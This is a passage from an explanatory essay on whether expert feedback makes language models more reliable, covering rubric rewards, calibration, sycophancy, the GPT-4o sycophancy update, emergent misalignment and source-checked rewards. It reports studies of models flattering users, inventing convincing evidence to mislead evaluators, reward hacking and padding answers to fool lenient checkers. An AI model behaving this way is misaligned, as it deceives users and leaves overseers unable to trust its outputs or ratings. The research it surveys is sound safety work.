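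Their most useful experiment compared different kinds of expert input. They trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
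| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating expert answers did worst. Expert examples did help Med-PaLM, but that model was about 77 times larger and probably had far more medical knowledge for the examples to bring out. Imitation also leaves the model's own mistakes uncorrected.

Switching from unguided ratings to rubrics raised the score by 8.1 points without any expert input. Having physicians write the rubrics added 2.8 points, and giving the model reference answers to work from added 3.9. The difference of about one point between those two methods could easily be chance. In a related test with slightly more training data, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers brought the score to 34.2%, almost as high as with the physicians' rubrics.

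Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial. Their results suggest only that it helps, and that much of it can come indirectly, through reference answers. They work at Scale AI, which sells expert data, so this conclusion is in the company's interest. To their credit, they published a comparison in which physicians' rubrics had no clear advantage. The test should have favoured those rubrics, because they came from the same project as the rubrics used to mark it.

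The experiment also has a limitation in the opposite direction, because its final scores come from HealthBench rubrics and can't reveal an error that neither the physicians nor the grader thought to look for. One of the training rubrics shows what can go wrong without an expert. For a chemistry question about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", the model that wrote the rubric made explaining "immulcifiers" a criterion worth 4 points. A chemist would probably have corrected the question.

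Experts might be most useful for writing the negative criteria. In another comparison, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing these from machine-written rubrics made no difference to the score. They suggest that useful negative criteria have to anticipate the mistakes a model is likely to make, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. In the paracetamol example, someone has to know that people often turn to ibuprofen and that it is a bad idea in cirrhosis.

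### Bigger gains and hidden losses

Later models have made larger gains. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model built on Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model. Most of Kimi-K2.6's failures on HealthBench were omissions rather than harmful statements, so the developers trained it on examples that targeted the missing points. Its score rose from 0.503 to 0.662 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.368 on the hardest HealthBench conversations.

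An earlier round of this training raised the two scores to 0.601 and 0.332, but the developers discarded it. In the conversations where the model got worse, its scores fell by 0.252 and 0.508, so patients asking those questions would have been much worse off even though the average scores rose. The developers then removed boilerplate from the training examples, added cleaner ones and trained for less time, which gave better results.

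These gains on HealthBench are real, but the developers were trying to improve the model's score on that benchmark. The gains don't show that the model would give better advice to patients with problems HealthBench doesn't cover.

Rubrics can also reduce the amount of expert time that training needs. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at Vanguard, an investment company, trained a small model to reword users' questions so that a search tool finds the right documents. Experts graded only about 100 reworded questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, which a language model applied throughout training.

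They explain the advantage with a short calculation. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the model makes G attempts at a question. If a pass-or-fail check marks them, the chance that all the attempts get the same mark, so that the model learns nothing, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each attempt has a 0.1 probability of passing, eight independent attempts all receive the same pass-or-fail reward 43% of the time. Graded scores make these ties rarer. In the experiment, attempts at the same question received different rewards 44% of the time with a graded reward and 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward. Two measures of how well the tool found the right documents improved by up to 6% and 6.7%.

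It isn't clear how much of this the experts contributed. The reward combined their criteria with an automatic score for the documents the model found, and that score also gave partial credit. The researchers also trained and tested the model on general search questions, which don't require knowledge of finance.

Rubrics are useful even when a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than either alone. When a program confirms that a mathematical answer is right, a rubric can still penalise a faulty step that led to it.

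### Would non-experts do as well?

Neither InstructGPT nor Med-PaLM shows how much specialists add over laypeople, because OpenAI didn't train a second InstructGPT with specialists and Google didn't train a second Med-PaLM with laypeople. The best test would be to give both groups the same prompts, instructions and amount of time, then train identical models on each group's work.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up, gives indirect evidence of what experts add. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised a flaw. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an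 hour per question on average and could use the web freely.

A rough calculation shows what this gap could mean for preference ratings. Assume that people either know the answer or guess. If they know a share k of the answers, then with four options

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

This puts k at about 0.12 for the non-experts and 0.53 for the experts. If each rater compares one right answer with one wrong answer, and guesses when they don't know, the non-experts pick the right one 56% of the time and the experts 77%. With enough ratings, a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to score the right answer higher than the wrong one by 0.24 from the non-experts' ratings and by 1.19 from the experts'.

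Adding more non-experts probably wouldn't make up for this. A majority vote of about 36 non-experts would be as accurate as one expert if their errors were independent, but people who can't judge the chemistry may all be swayed by the same confident style. Adding more of them would then make the vote more consistent without making it more accurate.

GPQA exaggerates the difference between experts and non-experts on ordinary questions, because its writers deliberately chose problems that outsiders can't solve. Raters usually see the model's explanation as well as its answer, which could help a non-expert spot a contradiction or persuade them of something false.

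Expert feedback is also limited by what the experts themselves can judge. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest subset, and models have improved substantially since. Once a model is right more often than a specialist, the specialist's unaided ratings will sometimes penalise correct answers. The specialist would then need more time, better tools or colleagues to check the work.

Many questions probably don't require expertise. A general annotator can tell whether a summary sticks to the text, or whether an answer is clear and follows the instructions. Experts matter when checking an answer requires already knowing a good deal about the subject.

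### What developers buy from experts

Developers evidently think expert feedback is worth paying for. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. If the GPQA arithmetic is roughly right, paying a physicist $170 an hour costs far less than paying three dozen non-specialists to rate the same answer.

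Most of this work pays less than the headline rates. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. They sell several kinds of material:

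- rubrics, and ideal answers that meet them
- step-by-step accounts of how an expert reached an answer, written in the style of a chatbot's reasoning
- questions that current models get wrong
- simulated workplaces, in which a team invents a company's emails, meeting notes and forecasts, and a second team uses them to set tasks that defeat a model.

The questions that models get wrong are hard to write, but developers can use them to see where experts' time would be most useful. Developers could also use the simulated workplaces to record some of the routine decisions that published sources leave out, although people acting out a job may choose differently from people doing it.

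Working conditions may lower the quality of the experts' work. Nearly all the workers said that requirements grew while pay and time limits shrank. One retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. She then began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her questions so that those chatbots couldn't answer them, and used another chatbot to make the text look human. The data companies forbid this because they sell the work as verified human expertise, but developers may still pay expert rates for a chatbot's suggestions.

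Data companies also advertise their workers' qualifications. Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI promotes lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. These companies profit when developers believe that experts are indispensable, and credentials don't show that a model learned anything from the workers who hold them. Developers' spending on expert data is somewhat better evidence that the data help, because developers can test whether their models improve. But they rarely publish those tests, and a company afraid of falling behind might buy expert data without knowing whether cheaper data would work as well.

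## When does feedback make a model less reliable?

Human ratings made InstructGPT invent fewer facts, but they can also make a model less reliable. Sometimes the raters don't know enough to judge an answer, and hiring experts should help. In other cases the problem is how developers collect or use the ratings, and experts' ratings would do the same damage as anyone else's.

### Losing calibration

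OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. On part of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each multiple-choice option with how often options given that probability were right. The two generally matched for the base model. They matched much less well after post-training, which made the probabilities a worse guide to which answers were right, although the model did equally well on exams and much better on TruthfulQA.

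One likely cause is that a reward, unlike the pretraining loss, doesn't push the model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of training with a reward like InstructGPT's (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the notation used for InstructGPT, it is

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) · e^(r / β)

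Suppose a model gives 2 g as the paracetamol limit 70% of the time and 4 g the other 30%. If the reward model scores the 2 g answer 1.5 points higher and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of 2 g by e³, or about 20. The model then gives the 2 g answer 98% of the time. The raters' preference may be some evidence for 2 g, but the size of the increase also depends on β, which is just a training setting.

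*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. Raters may add to the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

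The loss isn't inevitable, though. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes were better calibrated than their base versions. The studies used different models and measures of confidence, so it is hard to say which part of Qwen3's training accounts for the difference.

Developers can also repair calibration afterwards. The method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model to correct a post-trained model's confidence, without needing the right answers. Using a much smaller Google model, it cut GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.2% to 7.0%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes further fine-tuning instead. Methods of the first kind don't change the answers, and *DiCal* (2026),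 which describes another one, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

None of this is much of an argument for hiring experts. Experts who always picked the right answer would make the model more accurate, but their choices would still push the probability it gives its favoured answers towards 100%, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how sure the expert was.

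### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the models often gave up correct answers, even when they had said they were certain. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

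To see whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and then used those features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But any one feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by at most about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so the ratings can't be the only cause.

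Shapira and colleagues explain how a small bias in the ratings can turn into a large one in the model. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If M is the average of e^(r/β) within each group, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (M_agree / M_correct)

If a model agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training, every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction, and β is 0.5, training raises the odds of agreeing by a factor of 2.7. The model then agrees 40% of the time. With the same scores and β, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would then agree 2.7% of the time. A model that firmly rejects a false claim before training is therefore fairly safe from this effect.

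Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a bias is by having public reward models score answers to many prompts in which the user was mistaken. Each prompt had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

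Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops the increase in sycophancy is β · log(M_agree / M_correct), which is half a point in the example. This would only return the model to the 20% rate of agreement it started with. They didn't train a model with this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method also requires a program that can recognise agreement and someone who knows which claims are false. Experts or a good reference work could help identify those claims.

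### Who rates the answer

A rater may prefer an agreeable answer because it sounds kind, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. An expert is less likely to share the belief, but may still like the kindness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the problem of shared beliefs is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports data that partly fit this idea. For three sets of human ratings, it measures how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

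| Ratings | Who rated | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Much of the overall preference for agreeable answers was harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. More worryingly, the last column shows that Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured answers that endorsed a bad moral claim, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't. The datasets differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who rated the answers. But none of them relied on specialists, which suggests that developers can avoid a good deal of sycophancy without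 them, by changing whom they ask and what they ask for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

Expertise matters more when the misconception is hard to spot. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The workers hadn't asked the question and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

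Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on 20 such rubrics, copies of a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that rewarded the opposite. The researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble, so even this modest gap probably overstates the effect of a typical rubric.

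### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response.

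These testers were specialists in how models should behave, not in medicine or law, and even they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy. But their vague unease was a better guide than a popularity measure. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to delay a release over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

Users' approval is a poor measure of reliability because people like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. Experts would presumably react the same way when asking about their own personal conflicts.

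The 2026 measurements suggest that developers can largely prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The share of replies that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Sycophancy is probably not an unavoidable result of post-training, since the lowest rate was close to zero.

However, all 14 models became more sycophantic when a short profile of the user came just before the message. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Many chatbots now store such profiles, so developers may need to leave them out of the prompt when someone asks a factual question. The users and their messages were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often sycophancy happens in real conversations.

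### Errors that raters don't notice

Raters can only penalise the errors they notice, so training may teach a model to produce more wrong answers that look right. Wen and colleagues tested this with two kinds of task. In one, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they didn't know whether it came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

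The training made the models little or no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted far more of their wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of careful human ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

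After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One faulty program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

These results need a large caveat. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, it could learn only to sound right. When the critics used a newer model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas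 the original model's had stayed around 50%.

The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't test new human evaluators. They consider the reported effects "likely significantly inflated", which seems right for ordinary training. But the original result is still useful for showing what happens when the reward can't distinguish true from false. A layperson rating an answer about liver disease without a reference work is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story.

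Expertise alone may not have protected the evaluators. Wen and colleagues didn't compare people of different ability, but the ten who judged programs were experienced in Python and could run the code. They were still fooled, even though they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training.

Giving the original raters more time doesn't seem to have helped either. The careful ratings behind the first row of the table came from people with no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points, as it did with Chatbot Arena votes. This is weak evidence about time, since neither reward model could check an argument against the story. Nobody tested whether the final evaluators would have done better with an hour instead of three minutes.

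Better evidence probably helps most. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less. For medical answers, the nearest equivalent is a rater who has the guideline open and checks that each cited source exists and supports the claim. A specialist would do this faster and know which claims look suspicious, so this fault is a reason to use experts, provided they have the time and material to check.

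### When the experts are wrong

Experts make mistakes too, and training can reward a model for copying them. Suppose an expert writes 100 exam questions and gets 10 of the answers wrong. A model that is right about everything scores 90. A model that knows the other 90 answers and shares the expert's 10 misconceptions scores 100. With e for the share of wrong answers in the key,

score of a model that is always right = 1 − e

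Reinforcement learning on this exam would favour the second model. A model can score above 90 only by repeating at least one of the expert's errors, so any increase beyond 90 is a bad sign.

Random slips do less harm than shared misconceptions. If raters mark each answer wrongly with probability e, whether it is right or wrong, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − e and a wrong one earns e. The advantage of being right is

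(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

Correct answers keep an advantage in the ratings as long as raters do better than chance, so training still pushes the model towards the truth, but more weakly. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators misjudged 31.3% of the programs before reinforcement learning and 45.7% after it. If they misjudged correct and incorrect programs at the same rate, the gap between a correct program's chance of approval and an incorrect one's would shrink from 0.37 to 0.09. Training on the later ratings would teach the model very little about correctness.

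Those evaluators also disagreed with one another, even though programming has clear right answers. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the results of the full tests, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The physicians who judged HealthBench answers also agreed only moderately.

Preference training hides this kind of disagreement among experts. Suppose 70% of liver specialists prefer an answer that gives 2 g and 30% prefer one that gives 4 g. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score the 2 g answer 0.85 higher. If β is 0.5 and the model started out giving the two answers equally often, it would then give 2 g 84% of the time. A smaller β would push that closer to 100%. A user would see a confident answer and no sign that 30% of the specialists disagreed.

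Hiring better-qualified experts won't remove errors that a whole profession shares. Several experts working without a time limit can catch individual mistakes, but Wen and colleagues note that this is too expensive for large-scale training. It makes sense to save that effort for questions where experts disagree with each other, or where a strong model keeps giving an answer that isn't in the answer key. If the disagreement remains, the experts can reward answers that describe the disagreement.

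### Bad advice that spreads

A model trained on bad answers in one narrow field can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in various fields, including car maintenance, caused this, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning also caused it when the grader rewarded bad advice, so careless ratings could in principle do the same damage as careless demonstrations.

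A model may learn what sort of character gives the answers it is trained on, as well as the answers themselves. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a similar effect in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they lived in it. By the same logic, a model trained on thousands of examples of dangerous medical advice may start to imitate someone who wants to do harm.

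How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the training. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two small models separately on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and bad medical advice, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models, trained on the financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at a rate of 18% (± 8 points). Bad medical advice had a negligible effect on both models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent broad misalignment in 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it.

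The remedies take fairly little effort. Models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends checking them during training and stopping early. In most cases this prevented misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Training on correct examples can also reverse misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely, though in a model trained on insecure code rather than medical advice.

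An expert who occasionally gets a dose wrong is unlikely to make a model misaligned. The experiments used large amounts of deliberately bad advice, and the severity of the misalignment depended on how much of the data was incorrect. But subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a non-expert reviewer is most likely to miss subtle errors. A developer who buys thousands of medical answers from an unfamiliar supplier therefore has a good reason to pay a doctor to check a sample before training on them.

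## Can a model become reliable without experts?

Experts are expensive, disagree with one another and miss errors, so developers have good reasons to look for substitutes. They can have a program compare answers with known solutions, check an answer's claims against reference texts, or ask another language model to grade it. They can also let a model look things up when it answers questions.

### Problems with known answers

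The Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, without demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, and a program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over many attempts raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. DeepSeek had given the model no human demonstrations of reasoning, because it suspected they might keep the model from finding better methods. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.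 Researchers dispute whether such training creates new abilities, but it clearly made this model more reliable at these problems.

People still had to supply problems with correct answers. The saving is that one answer key can score any number of attempts.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant, though. Its answers mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read, and it had limited ability in writing and open-ended questions. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and used reward models for general questions. It avoided reward models for mathematics and code because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. Even for general questions, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer training on them could also lead to reward hacking.

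Developers have trained models on medical multiple-choice exams, which have answer keys, but most clinical and legal questions do not. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way sometimes gave the answer immediately, without the detailed reasoning they were supposed to write.

Even when doctors know the right diagnosis, rewarding a model for including it in its answer can teach the wrong skill. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens, about 40 words, of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal published the cases after GPT-5's pretraining data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised them. GPT-5's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases but ranked it first in only 12%. Rewarding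 any list that contains the right diagnosis would therefore teach a model to guess well from the opening sentence, when a doctor needs it to weigh the whole case.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models with imperfect checkers on an artificial task where the true quality of every step could be computed. When the checker was too lenient, the model padded its answers. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true measure of faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Outside an artificial task like this, a developer would see only the checker's score.

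### Rewarding honest confidence

Pass-or-fail rewards encourage guessing, just as tests do when they don't penalise errors. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a simple change. The model states its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. With z equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

reward = z − (q − z)²

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table shows the model's expected score when it states different levels of confidence.

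| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The model does best by stating 30%. In general, if the answer has a probability p of being right,

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, so the model scores highest when it states its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also scores higher by giving its best answer.

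Some other penalties for miscalibration would backfire. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence would score −0.31 on average. It would score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, so training would favour deliberate errors.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied paragraphs with each question, but left out one or both of the relevant ones two-thirds of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

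| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the error was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 without it, at nearly the same accuracy. On the six other tests, the error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training, but a doctor couldn't safely rely on confidence figures that are off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

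A model can also have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it stated 62% confidence in every answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward. Calibration error fell, but the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

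The likely cause is that the models gave few low confidence figures for the training to reward. Before this training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar failure with Qwen3-14B, whose average confidence stayed at 91–93% through 437 training steps although its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Those runs were only lightly tuned, so they show that the method is hard to get working but don't show that it can't work.

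Wang and colleagues address this with demonstrations that don't require an expert to write them. The model answers each question 50 times, and a program gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30% of the attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 65% and the wrong ones 15%, so the average target is still 30%. They fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, then start reinforcement learning. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The method still requires an answer key, so it doesn't directly help with questions that only a specialist can mark.

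### Sources as the judge

Developers can use credible sources to score a model's answers as well as to provide its training text. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers had a Llama model write several answers to each prompt, which asked for a short biography or information about a medical condition. GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The answer's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The researchers then used preference training to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

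Llama 2's wrong claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and its correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. In its medical answers, wrong claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct ones rose slightly. Human checkers confirmed the improvement in an older Llama model, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The answers became less conversational, and the facts in a biography no longer always came in chronological order.

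The trained model has no access to Wikipedia when it answers, so much of the benefit probably comes from leaving out shaky claims. Tian and colleagues also tried a version with no reference text, which scored each claim by how consistently the model answered when asked about it 20 times. For Llama 2's biographies, this reduced wrong claims just as much, to 2.1, but correct claims fell to 11.3. Using the model's own consistency thus removed many errors, but checking against a source also increased the number of correct claims.

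Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a successor at Meta that scores new answers throughout training. A program extracts the claims in an answer and checks them against web search results. If F of the T claims have support,

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. λ and μ set the weights of the last two. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations.

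| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the most accurate claims gave the least helpful answers. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model can also improve its accuracy by saying less. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate its own most accurate answers, the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. The relevance term prevented most of this, but it relies on a language model's rating. No people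 checked the final answers, because of the cost.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B this way lowered its hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model said "I don't know" more often. Its score on a test of general helpfulness dropped by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when it was trained with a graded reward.

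A model could earn full marks by answering "I don't know" to every question, since that answer never contradicts a web page. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT, discourages this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

Source-checking has two limits that better software won't remove. The result depends on the reference, which in this case was whatever a Google search returned and so wasn't necessarily credible. The method also scores only claims. If a patient with cirrhosis asks about paracetamol and the model asks whether they drink, the response contains no claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' formula would give it nothing for accuracy or detail, and the all-or-nothing check would score it the same as "I don't know".

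### Models as graders

In AI feedback, a language model scores answers against written principles or a rubric. Because it reads the whole answer, it can give credit for asking a good question. AI feedback is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it can replace them only where it gives the same scores they would.

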